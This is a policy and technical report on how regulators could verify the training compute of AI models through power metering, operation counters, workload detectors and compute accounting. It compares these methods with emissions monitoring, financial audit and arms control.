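Numbers with more bits need more circuitry. Their values also affect power use, because a circuit uses energy when it switches between 0 and 1, and multiplying zeros causes little switching. The computing platform didn't let the researchers fix the clock speed, so they estimated its effect from the physics of the chip.

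Storage made little difference because this calculation used each number many times after fetching it. Other work moves more data for each operation. *TokenJoule* (2026), which models the energy use of language models, lists about 105 pJ for moving one byte to or from the A100's main memory, about the energy of 150 operations in the chip's matrix units at 0.70 pJ each. It lists 12.97 pJ for an operation in the same 16-bit format outside those units. The conversion factor therefore depends on more than the number format.

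A cooperative developer can narrow the uncertainty a lot. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) measured almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU and predicted power from utilization, the reverse of what a regulator would do. With one straight-line formula per type of GPU, the predictions were off by about 10% on average. With a separate formula for each number format and batch size (here, how many texts the chip processes at once), the error fell to about 1%.

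A 10% error in power can mean a larger percentage error in computation. On the A100, each percentage point of utilization added about 4.5 watts. The average error in power for that chip was 11%. If the chip drew 300 watts, that error would be 33 watts, or about 7 points of utilization. For a run at 40% utilization, that is nearly a fifth of the computation.

The single formula also failed when a chip processed one text at a time. Utilization fell below 1.3%, but power stayed at about 60% of what it was with 128 texts at a time, because the chip spent most of its time moving data. A regulator who assumed a typical energy per operation would greatly overestimate the computation in that case.

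### How much a power trace can miss

Enskat and Wiesner's GPUs were not trying to mislead anyone, but a developer might. Suppose an operator declares the work its chip did, and an auditor wants to know whether the chip also did something else. The auditor can object only if the meter shows more energy than the declared work could honestly have used. Since the energy per operation is uncertain, the auditor has to allow for its highest plausible value. If the declared work really used less, the difference could have powered hidden operations. Uncertainty about the overhead leaves room for more:

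hidden operations ≤ (*R* × declared operations + *V*) / *m*

*R* is the width of the range of energy per declared operation, *V* is the uncertainty in the overhead energy, and *m* is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden operations must also fit into the time the declared work left free. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calls the smaller of the energy and time limits β and states it as a share of the machine's declared capacity, which is the number of operations the chip could have done at peak speed in the declared number format.

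For declared work in a 16-bit format, the researchers measured 1.10–2.19 pJ per operation. The overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts, and a hidden operation took at least 0.51 pJ. The worst case arises when the declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity. The uncertain energy per operation then leaves room for

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 0.90

of the capacity. At the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second, the uncertain overhead leaves room for another 0.26, which brings β to 1.16.

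The power trace therefore can't rule out an amount of hidden work greater than the chip's full capacity in the declared format. β can exceed 1 because the A100's peak speed for 8-bit operations is twice its speed for 16-bit ones. If the auditor knew that any hidden work also used a 16-bit format, as large training runs probably would, β would fall to 0.66.

The figure of 1.16 may be too pessimistic, because it combines the extremes of three measurements, and perhaps no real workload could reach all of them at once. A further experiment tested how much of the gap was real by comparing pairs of runs on another A100 that used the same total energy, one with hidden work and one without. The hidden work reached 41% of capacity and still passed the auditor's test, so the true limit for that auditor lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

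Extra information lowers β. Each row of this table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the auditor also knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The declared work really ran, in the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The declared work's energy per operation, from running it again on the auditor's own hardware | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work resembles one of two language-model calculations that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
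| The chip was active throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Even the first condition needs more than a meter, since power readings can't confirm that the declared work ran.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Energy per operation depends on the chip's clock speed and voltage, which a power meter doesn't measure. If the auditor repeated the work without knowing them, β would stay at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed, but no method is ready for use. The 0.34 figure also depends on the auditor's hardware matching the operator's to within 0.05 pJ per operation. Four A100s of the same model agreed to within 2–3%, which is roughly equivalent to that tolerance. With a gap of 0.2 pJ, which the researchers suggest for chips from different makers, β would be about 0.54.

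The third condition concerns the operator's aims. Realistic language-model calculations used at least 2.53 pJ per operation, five times the minimum of 0.51 pJ, so the same spare energy would power only a fifth as many operations. An inspector can't tell from the meter alone whether the hidden work was of this kind.

All these figures come from single A100s, and the researchers give no formula for a whole data centre. As a rough illustration, a cluster of 20,000 H100s can perform at most about 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days in BF16. A β of 0.41 would allow 2.1 × 10²⁵ of these to be hidden, twice the EU's upper threshold, while a β of 0.059 would allow 3 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold.

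### How accurate the power readings are

The researchers read the energy from the A100's own counter, which they trusted as a laboratory instrument. An auditor couldn't trust that counter, because the operator controls the chip. A separate meter on the power cable would have its own error and would also record power lost in voltage conversion and cooling. Both would widen the range of possible overhead and raise β.

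*Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested the power sensors built into more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and compared about 20 of them with an external meter. NVIDIA's documentation gave an accuracy of ±5 watts, but the errors were closer to ±5% of the reading, or ±35 watts for a chip drawing 700 watts.

Each sensor was consistent, however. On a given GPU, the sensor's readings and the external meter's fell almost exactly on a straight line, so an operator could correct most of the error by calibrating each sensor once. The errors also differed from chip to chip with no clear pattern. If they were fully independent, a 5% error per chip would shrink to 0.05% in the total for 10,000 chips.

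The A100's sensor also misses three-quarters of the running time, because it averages power over only 25 milliseconds of every 100. The H100's sensor does the same in one of its settings, but by default it reports an average over one second. With a test load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the A100's energy readings varied by up to 30%. When Yang and colleagues inserted short delays so that the sensor measured different parts of the cycle, the variation fell below 5%. Over weeks of training, the gaps would probably matter less than the ±5% error, unless the workload kept repeating in time with the sensor.

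Sensors on a server's circuit board can be more accurate. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) reports that such sensors were accurate to within 5% on the supercomputer Frontier and 1% on a newer system, Portage, in tests during product development. But on Portage, the readings for two of the four processors in each server include about 30 watts for network cards. A meter farther from the chip generally includes the power used by more equipment that does no training.

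External instruments can be much more accurate than any of these. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) checked the built-in readings of a server with four H100s against a calibrated meter on the server's power supplies. The meter had a rated error of 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range.

Better meters would improve the estimate of computation only a little. Uncertainty about the energy per operation accounts for 0.90 of the worst-case β of 1.16, while an allowance for meter error accounts for about 0.05.

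### What kind of work ran

The pattern of power use over time can show whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Telling the two apart doesn't require converting watts to operations, so uncertainty about the energy used per operation matters much less. Two studies from late 2026 tested the idea, one on a real GPU and the other on simulated data centres.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200. The probe took about 200,000 readings a second and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU trained a small language model, ran it to answer prompts, sat idle or did other work.

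The detector learned only from examples of the declared work, idling and answering prompts, and flagged any five-second stretch that looked different. Detectors that learn from labelled examples of training can miss training disguised in ways their examples didn't include, a weakness this approach avoids. Kimpson cites two earlier detectors of that kind that were 97–98% accurate in ordinary conditions, but their detection rates fell as low as 43% against some unfamiliar disguises.

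| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Five-second stretches of training, including five kinds of disguise | at least 99.9% flagged |
| Episodes of training hidden among declared work | all 188 detected, after a median of 3 seconds |
| Five-second stretches of the model writing text | 0.6% wrongly flagged |
| Continuous monitoring of declared work | one false alarm in 8.8 hours |

The monitor raises an alarm only after three of five consecutive stretches look wrong, which is why it gave so few false alarms. But the GPU was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours. It generated text for less than half an hour, too little to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour during that work. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours on each GPU would add up to more than 1,100 an hour in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs.

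The method also depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle, which an auditor would quickly notice. With other faulty recordings, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so nobody would notice the failure. Kimpson therefore recommends that auditors witness the recordings and occasionally run known training to see whether the monitor reacts. One such check would have exposed the fault in this case, but it wouldn't expose every fault.

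A detector based on a few minutes of one day's text generation wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, so recordings from a single day weren't enough either. An alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared, because the monitor reacted about as strongly to scientific-style calculations as to training.

Kimpson tested one GPU and one model with 168 million parameters, and the disguises were not designed to defeat this detector. A company that serves many models to millions of users would have far more kinds of normal work to record.

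The second study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), used a much coarser signal, the power use of a whole data centre. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the data centre's power use rises and falls about once a second. The paper presents a detector for this rhythm.

The rhythm is hard to find because it speeds up and slows down, for example when one slow chip delays the others. The detector cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each one. It then searches for the path through the pieces that stays on strong frequencies without jumping much between pieces. Training produces such a path, while answering questions spreads power changes over many frequencies.

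In simulations, the detector found at least 96% of training runs that the operator wasn't trying to hide. It gave a false alarm in 1% of the five-minute periods when the main workload was answering questions. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Averaging each reading over a full second had almost the same effect, because it smooths out a rhythm that repeats every second. A meter that filters out fast changes before taking its readings would need about 3.4 readings a second.

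A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate per period would produce about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from a whole day, which cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per day.

They simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Seven concealed training in at most about a quarter of the five-minute periods. The strongest form of the eighth concealed it in 73% of them, but the day-long test still caught 87% of those runs. In a small experiment, a model trained this way needed 93% more computation to perform as well as one trained normally.

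These results are less certain than those from the H200, because all the power traces were simulated. The simulated training follows published measurements, but the researchers designed the model of question answering themselves and had no real traces to check it against. The detector also responds to any strong rhythm of the right speed, which processing a large batch of documents might produce. The power control in an A100 also creates a rhythm of its own. If the operator has installed energy storage to steady its demand on the grid, the meter would have to be between the storage and the chips.

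Neither detector measures how many operations a training run took. Detecting that a run took place would be enough to enforce a rule that bans training at a particular site, but it would not show whether the run exceeded the EU's thresholds, which are set in operations.

### Compute accounting

Power meters can also help with compute accounting, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) defined as estimating how much computation a cloud customer consumed. Cloud companies can make this estimate from billing data, and the total is an upper limit on the size of any one job. Baker and colleagues also compare the total with the declared uses. They describe three options.

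| Option | How the auditor finds the total | How the auditor credits declared work |
|---|---|---|
| A. Assume efficient work | Counts the hours when chips were active | Divides the declared operations by the speed of a well-run job |
| B. Estimate operations | Converts power and other readings into hardware operations | Allows a fixed number of hardware operations for each declared model operation |
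| C. Match patterns | Counts the hours when chips were active | Credits the hours whose power pattern fits the declared work |

All three depend on checking that the declared work happened, for example by repeating randomly chosen parts of it on trusted chips. They also cover only the data centres the auditor knows about.

Option A requires the least metering, since the meter only has to show when the chips were running. Suppose a company has 1,000 H100s for 30 days. It declares a training run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP and another 5 × 10²² FLOP for answering customers, both in BF16. The auditor believes well-run jobs of these kinds reach 45% and 10% utilization, respectively.

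| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available: 1,000 chips for 30 days | 720,000 |
| Credited for training at 45% utilization | 500,000 |
| Credited for answering customers at 10% utilization | 140,000 |
| Idle, according to the meters | 18,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 62,000 |

At 45% utilization, the missing 62,000 chip-hours would be enough for a hidden run of about 10²³ FLOP, the EU's lower threshold. But the declared training may have reached only 40% utilization, in which case it took 562,000 chip-hours and nothing is missing.

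Conversely, if the auditor assumed 40% from the start and the company really reached 45%, the company could hide a run of that size and its reported computation would still match the auditor's estimate. Baker and colleagues therefore want the auditor to assume a high utilization that developers can reach in practice. They suggest giving technical help to honest developers that fall short.

Option B replaces the assumed utilization with an estimate of hardware operations, so it depends on the energy per operation, which is uncertain. It also has to allow for operations that chips repeat to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the rules allowed 1.33 hardware operations for each model operation, which is enough to repeat the whole forward pass, the auditor would accept 1.33 × 10²⁵ and ask about the remaining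 1.7 × 10²⁴. The rules could forbid repeated operations, but that would make training considerably less efficient.

Kimpson's H200 experiment is an early test of the idea behind option C, but it used only one chip. Baker and colleagues would have the auditor record the expected patterns on its own hardware, whereas Kimpson recorded them on the GPU being monitored. It is still unclear whether an operator could imitate a declared pattern while using fewer chip-hours than it claimed. Auditors could use option C alongside option A, for example to check whether a job's pattern suggests that it ran more efficiently than they had assumed.

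Computation is easier to account for in this way than the other inputs to an AI model, because high-end AI chips have few other uses and fill large buildings, while a company can copy a dataset or an algorithm onto a small drive. Even so, Baker and colleagues expect outside sensors to work best where a small undeclared share of computation would be tolerable. They think this is more likely in the early years of an agreement, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capabilities with less computation, so the same undeclared share will be enough to train a more capable model each year.

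## Whether the compute methods play the same roles as the emissions methods

Each of the main ways to find a model's training compute has a rough counterpart among the ways to find a power station's emissions.

| Emissions | Training compute | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel burned × its carbon content | 6 × parameters × tokens | Closely |
| Metered fuel × a default factor | Chip-hours × peak speed × an assumed utilization | In form, but the assumed number is far less certain |
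| Instruments in the stack | A counter of operations in the chip | Fairly closely, but the counter includes operations the law leaves out |
| Emissions inferred from the electricity a plant generated | Computation inferred from the electricity chips used | In form, but the conversion is far less certain |

### How well each pair matches

The calculation from fuel and the architecture-based estimate both multiply a recorded quantity, tonnes or tokens, by a factor that hardly depends on how well the machine ran. A tonne of carbon produces almost the same amount of carbon dioxide in a good boiler as in a poor one, and a token takes the same number of model operations on a fast chip as on a slow one. Both methods also miss anything left out of the record, such as methane that leaks before it reaches the burner, or text that a model generates during reinforcement learning but that isn't counted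 among the training tokens.

*Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026), a method for companies reporting emissions from their use of AI, already treats tokens as activity data. It separates uncertainty about the token count from uncertainty about the emission factor. A company reports a range for the token count only if it estimates the count from messages or user accounts instead of measuring it directly. Developers could report 6 × parameters × tokens in the same way, with one uncertainty for the token count and another for the factor.

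Estimating compute from chip-hours and an assumed utilization is a weaker match for calculating emissions from metered fuel and a default factor, because utilization varies much more. The EU's default emission factors for different types of coal differ by only about 7%, while Baker and colleagues put the utilization of AI chips anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware.

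A closer counterpart would be to estimate a power station's emissions from its running hours. Suppose an inspector knew only that the example coal station ran for 8,000 hours and could emit at most 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide an hour. Assuming a load of 40% would give 1.28 million tonnes, and assuming 90% would give 2.88 million. The true figure is 2.44 million. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, describes a version of the compute estimate that multiplies chip-days by peak speed and leaves out utilization. For the station, that would give the upper limit of 3.2 million tonnes. The brief accepts this method for initial assessments but calls the calculation from the model's architecture more precise.

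A stack monitor and an operation counter both measure the regulated quantity where it arises, so neither needs a record of the inputs. A plant operator can change fuels, or a developer can change training techniques, without changing the instrument. The main practical difference is that American coal plants have used stack monitors since the 1990s, while no regulator yet has an operation counter for chips that it could trust.

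Inferring computation from power use resembles inferring emissions from electricity output, because both convert an amount of energy into another quantity at an assumed rate. The rate is fairly steady across coal plants. Among the 210 American plants that Quick compared, emissions per megawatt-hour calculated from fuel had a standard deviation of about 7% of the average. On an A100 chip, however, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two within a single 16-bit format and by a factor of 25 across formats.

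Other signals can narrow the range. *FLOP Around and Find Out* describes an estimator that combines a chip's power use with its memory traffic and its traffic with other chips. On training runs not used for calibration, its median error was 10.4%. When the author disguised the runs, the median error rose to about 25% with the most effective disguise, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. With an error that large, a run of 1.69 × 10²⁵ FLOP would appear just under the EU's upper threshold.

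### Operations leave nothing to weigh

If a coal plant left a trainload of coal out of its records, an inspector might still find the carbon in the stockpile, the ash or the stack gas. Operations aren't conserved the way carbon is. A multiplication turns some electricity into heat and produces a number that the chip soon overwrites. The finished model is the same size however long the developer trained it, so its size doesn't show how many operations the training used.

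The nearest substitute for a carbon balance is the fixed capacity of a set of chips. In a day, 1,000 H100s can perform at most about 8.5 × 10²² operations in BF16, and a developer can't save an unused hour for later. Compute accounting relies on this limit. But a carbon balance gives a closer estimate, because only about 2% of the carbon in coal stays in the ash. A training run typically uses 20–60% of the chips' capacity, and an auditor has to decide how much of the rest was really wasted.

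Capacity also depends on the job, which gives a dishonest developer another way to hide work. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers:

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Server 1 can perform | 100 operations | 200 operations |
| Server 2 can perform | 200 operations | 100 operations |

A compute auditor may need to know which server did which job, though an auditor of a coal plant doesn't have to worry about which boiler burned which coal. For example, a developer could claim that server 1 did job A and server 2 did job B, for a total of 200 operations. If it actually swapped the jobs so that each server did the one that suited it, it could have performed 400. It could then show the auditor 100 operations of each job and hide the other 200, and both servers would appear fully occupied. The auditor could prevent this by requiring developers to assign jobs efficiently.

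Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres to count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The resulting record would list an opening stock, deliveries and removals, like the record for a coal stockpile. It would show how much computing a developer could have done, but not how much it did.

### Two correct figures for one model

If fuel records and stack instruments give different totals for the same carbon dioxide, at least one is wrong. But a calculation of training compute and an operation counter can differ even if both are right, because the calculation includes only the operations that the algorithm requires, while the counter also includes those that the chips repeat to save memory. The repeated operations can add a third to the calculated total.

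Like the European Commission (2025), the Frontier Model Forum would leave these repeats out of training compute, because it thinks they don't make the model more capable. A regulator that doesn't know how much a developer repeated can't treat a gap of 10% or even 30% as evidence of a mistake. In the Commission's example of a lignite plant, a gap of 5% is enough to start an investigation.

The closest parallel in emissions law is the EU's sustainability criteria for biomass. Burning wood produces the same gas whether or not the wood meets the criteria, so the operator needs paperwork to prove which kind it burned. A repeated multiplication is likewise physically identical to the original, so telling them apart would require the training code.

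Laws can also differ in which kinds of arithmetic they count. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* notes that the former American reporting rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The AI Act's definition mentions only floating-point numbers. On a literal reading, a developer that did some of its training with 8-bit integers could leave those operations out in the EU, although a counter might include them. The Frontier Model Forum would count every numerical operation the same.

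A given amount of carbon dioxide also causes the same warming whichever plant emits it, but operations don't all add equally to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that reasons step by step. After a small amount of training in reasoning, o1 did much better on difficult science and mathematics questions. Epoch AI argues that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have improved GPT-4o very little. Two models can therefore differ greatly in ability even if every method gives the same total for both.

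### One chip, many models

All the emissions from a power station's stack come from that station, but a chip's computation may not all go toward training one model. The chip might be used to train one model in the morning and answer questions with another in the afternoon, or to do both at once.

For chips that do two jobs in different number formats, Erben and colleagues suggest a cautious rule that the regulator use the peak speed for the format with the fewest bits. If a chip trained one model in a 16-bit format while running another in an 8-bit format, this could double the estimate for the training. Developers could avoid this by putting the work that counts toward the estimate and the work that doesn't on separate chips, but moving data between the two groups of chips might slow the work down.

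If two companies' boilers shared a chimney, the companies would probably use their fuel records to divide the measured total between them. A regulator that metered a shared cluster would similarly have to use the developer's logs to divide the total among models. The figure for each model would then depend on the same developer's records that the meter was meant to check.

It isn't always clear what counts as one model, a problem that seldom arises with power stations. Developers often make many variants from one base model. If several exceed a threshold, the Frontier Model Forum would have the developer report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. It would treat a chatbot and a safety filter as separate models unless the developer had trained them together.

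### Testing the instruments

Operation counters have a clear advantage over stack instruments because testers can check them at full scale. No laboratory can send a known flow of gas up a full-size chimney. But multiplying two 2,048-by-2,048 tables of numbers takes about 2 × 2,048³, or 17.2 billion, operations on any chip. An H100 could do it in about 17 millionths of a second at peak speed, so a tester could repeat it many thousands of times and compare the counter's reading with the known total.

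*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* describes an experiment in which researchers kept an A100 busy with the same work for about 30% of a ten-second period, then added different numbers of extra multiplications of known size. Energy use rose almost exactly in a straight line, by 0.77 picojoules for each extra 16-bit operation and 0.53 for each 8-bit one. The method resembles releasing a known amount of tracer gas into a duct. The results show that power readings can track computation very well when the tester knows what kind of work the chip is doing, which an auditor usually doesn't.

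Passing a test also doesn't prove that a counter is accurate the rest of the time. Rigged firmware could detect a standard test calculation, report it correctly, and undercount everything else. Testers could make the test harder to detect by mixing calculations of known size into ordinary work.

The choice of reference matters too. *FLOP Around and Find Out* calibrated its estimator against a software tool that counts operations as a program runs. If the tool missed some kind of operation, the estimator would probably miss it as well, and the two would still agree. Power stations have the same problem when testers adjust a flow monitor to match an inaccurate probe.

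### Who else has a record

A coal plant's fuel figures are believable partly because the seller also knows how much coal the plant bought. No seller can check a developer's token count in this way, since even a company that sells the developer text can't know how many times the model went through it.

When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, that outside company has a record of the rental. According to Erben and colleagues, it also knows which hardware the customer used and how the chips were connected. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks has probably trained a large model.

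Developers with their own data centres leave no such record, but most of them still have to buy electricity. The AI Act requires them to document a model's known or estimated energy use, and Erben and colleagues suggest regulators use that figure to estimate chip-hours. For example, if the chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B drew 700 watts each, they would have used about 21.6 gigawatt-hours over 30.84 million chip-hours. A developer that reported half of those chip-hours would have to explain the other 10.8 gigawatt-hours on its electricity bill. It could say the electricity went to other models, and the supplier could not check this.

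### What an error costs

Any error in a coal station's emissions figure changes the number of allowances the station owes, while an error in a training compute estimate matters only if the model is close to a threshold.

Suppose 100 models have training compute between about 3.2 × 10²⁴ and 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Half of them are above the EU's upper threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

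| If every estimate is too low by | Models wrongly placed below the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1 |
| 30% | 15 |
| 50% | 30 |

The Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, while the EU's strictest standard for a large stack is 2.5%. The looser standard makes sense if the compute threshold is used only to select models for closer examination. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using it this way, as a "filter" and a trigger for further scrutiny.

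But a threshold also concentrates the incentive to cheat among developers just above it. In a carbon market, a plant of any size saves the price of one allowance for each tonne it leaves out. A developer whose model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP gains nothing from lowering its estimate, while one at 1.05 × 10²⁵ could avoid all the extra duties by lowering its estimate by 5%. Errors in estimates just below the threshold are therefore more likely to be deliberate than errors elsewhere.

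### The case for the comparison

The most useful lessons from emissions apply equally to estimating the number of operations in a training run. The American coal plants showed that an instrument can be less accurate than a calculation, and that averaging won't remove an error that every reading shares.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies track money, energy and carbon emissions with common standards, but that no standard for tracking compute is generally accepted. This makes it hard to audit a company's compute use or compare it with another company's. Even divisions of the same large company may record their compute use differently.

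The European Commission expects developers to document how they estimate training compute, what they assume and how uncertain the estimates are. This documentation is similar to part of a power station's monitoring plan, but an authority has to approve the station's plan.

### The case against it

A coal plant's fuel and stack figures can be checked against each other because both account for the same carbon at one site, and an outside seller can confirm the amount of fuel. Estimates of training compute have no equivalent link. If an operation counter gives a higher figure than a calculation, the reason could be recomputation, work on another model, an honest mistake or fraud. If a chip-hour estimate agrees with the calculation, the developer may have worked out the utilization from the same token count used in the calculation.

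Regulators don't have trustworthy counters, so today they can only compare one calculation of training compute with another, often from records kept by the same company. The analogy with emissions can make this look like checking emissions calculated from fuel against emissions measured at the stack. A regulator that believed it had two independent results might stop looking for errors too soon.

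This objection is convincing about cross-checks, but it doesn't weaken the argument for common standards or the lessons about error. Those lessons are useful because they explain why agreement between two figures can be such weak evidence that either is accurate.

### Financial audit as a model

CSET's closest comparison is with financial accounting. A company with accounts at several banks can combine them in one set of books because American companies follow shared rules, the Generally Accepted Accounting Principles. CSET wants similar rules for compute, so that a customer of several cloud companies could add up its use. It suggests that standards bodies such as NIST develop the rules with the large companies that already track their own compute use.

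Accounting is in some respects a better analogy for compute than emissions monitoring is. Profit depends on accounting rules as well as events, so two correct figures can differ if they follow different rules. Accountants also routinely divide shared costs, such as a factory's rent, among several products, which is much like dividing a cluster's computation among models.

Erben and colleagues borrow another idea from finance. Banks have to identify their customers to prevent money laundering, and cloud companies could similarly identify any customer that uses more than a certain amount of compute. The cloud companies might also have to record who owns the customer and what the compute is for. The former US Executive Order 14110 required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models.

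Financial regulators also depend on insiders. Baker and colleagues estimate that whistleblowers contributed to about $2 billion or more in fines imposed by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023. The EU's whistleblower protections already cover breaches of the AI Act. An employee might reveal a false token count that comparing estimates would not expose.

For a rule like the AI Act's, financial audit is probably a better analogy than emissions monitoring. The developer is a known company, the law defines the quantity, and the regulator can demand documents. But auditors prefer to confirm a company's figures with its bank, and a developer that owns its data centres has no comparable outside party to confirm its chip-hours.

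### Arms control as a model

Arms control is a more useful comparison when the concern is an undeclared training run. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, assesses whether each country's declarations are both correct and complete. Comparing a calculation with chip-hours can help show that a declared figure is correct, but it can't reveal a model that the developer left out. This limit matters more for AI than for power stations, because a large chimney is hard to hide, while a training run is one job among many in a data centre.

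Baker and colleagues based their proposals on the IAEA's distinction. Inspectors would read the meters' logs on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner could examine a random sample of the meters for hidden functions. If the evidence was ambiguous, inspectors would first ask for an explanation. They could then inspect more intensively, ask to see the developer's code, and in extreme cases demand that the developer switch off some of its chips.

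When a nuclear facility's records show a discrepancy, the IAEA can measure the material again, because the uranium and plutonium, like the carbon in a coal pile, are still there. AI inspectors could recount the chips, but they could not recount the operations those chips had already performed.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to enforce a ban on large training runs without counting operations. Inspectors would make sure that chips were in small groups, for example of 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's written answers but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when training a model together.

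Measures like these make sense for a treaty between governments that expect each other to cheat. Many of them still need years of research, and they would be excessive for checking whether a company has crossed the EU's reporting threshold.

### A weights and measures office for compute

*Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, an essay on LessWrong, takes the International Bureau of Weights and Measures as its model. It proposes that publicly funded computing centres publish their chips' readings with a description of what the chips were doing. Researchers could then test their methods on known work at a realistic scale. One candidate is the Swiss supercomputer Alps, which has more than 10,000 NVIDIA chips and trains the open Apertus models.

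The essay's precedent is Galmon, a network of receivers that volunteers built after Europe's Galileo navigation satellites failed for about a week in July 2019. Within roughly two months, it was publicly tracking the satellites' clocks and orbits. The volunteers could do this because the satellites broadcast to everyone in a published format. Chip readings, however, stay inside the data centre unless the operator releases them, and the operator can change them first. The essay also concedes that the operators who volunteered would be the ones nobody was worried about, and that an AI company might use participation as an excuse to avoid stricter checks.

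A measurement body could still be valuable without catching violators. NIST doesn't enforce emissions rules, but its model smokestack revealed errors in the probes that testers use to audit power stations. A similar body for compute could measure how accurate each method is before a regulator relied on it.

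## When a regulator should require calculation, measurement or both

The European Commission's guidelines let developers choose the method, provided the figure is accurate to within 30% "in the providers' best judgement". One reason for the wide margin is that developers may have to estimate compute before training has finished.

The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It apparently had not revised them by early December 2026.

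The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the power to fine took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years. If the draft is adopted, a developer near a threshold would be wise to keep its training records for ten years.

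In an open letter in November, campaign groups and researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about compute. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### What 30% means at the threshold

The margin is 30% of the reported figure. If a developer reports *R*, the true figure should lie between 0.7 × *R* and 1.3 × *R*. That range includes the upper threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP whenever

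10²⁵ / 1.3 ≤ *R* ≤ 10²⁵ / 0.7

which is from about 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.43 × 10²⁵. A report in this band doesn't show which side of the threshold the model is on. For example, a developer could honestly estimate 9.9 × 10²⁴ for a model that really took 1.28 × 10²⁵.

If 100 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 3.2 × 10²⁴ and 3.2 × 10²⁵, about 27 would fall in the band. With a 5% margin, about four would.

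Developers whose compute estimates fall just below the threshold don't have to notify the Commission, so it may never see those estimates, even when they are doubtful. These developers usually have to keep technical documentation and provide it on request, but open-source models are exempt under certain conditions unless they pose systemic risk. The developer of an open-source model estimated at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore not have to notify the Commission or keep this documentation, although the Commission could still ask for information.

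A single margin also fits most models badly. A developer that reports a figure below the threshold can be sure of the result if its estimate is too low by less than

10²⁵ / *R* − 1

A model estimated at 10²⁴ FLOP would reach a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only if its actual compute were 900% higher than the estimate. The figure is 100% for a model estimated at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 11% for one at 9 × 10²⁴. A 30% error margin is therefore stricter than necessary for the first two models and too loose for the third. The EU's carbon market requires more accuracy from larger plants, and a compute rule could similarly require more accuracy for models closer to the threshold.

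### American rules

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The definition, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes no estimation method or margin of error. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, but the report doesn't have to include training compute.

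New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold and also counts later training, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original version covered only models whose compute had also cost more than $100 million. A regulator could have checked that cost against invoices, but the final version follows California's definition. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

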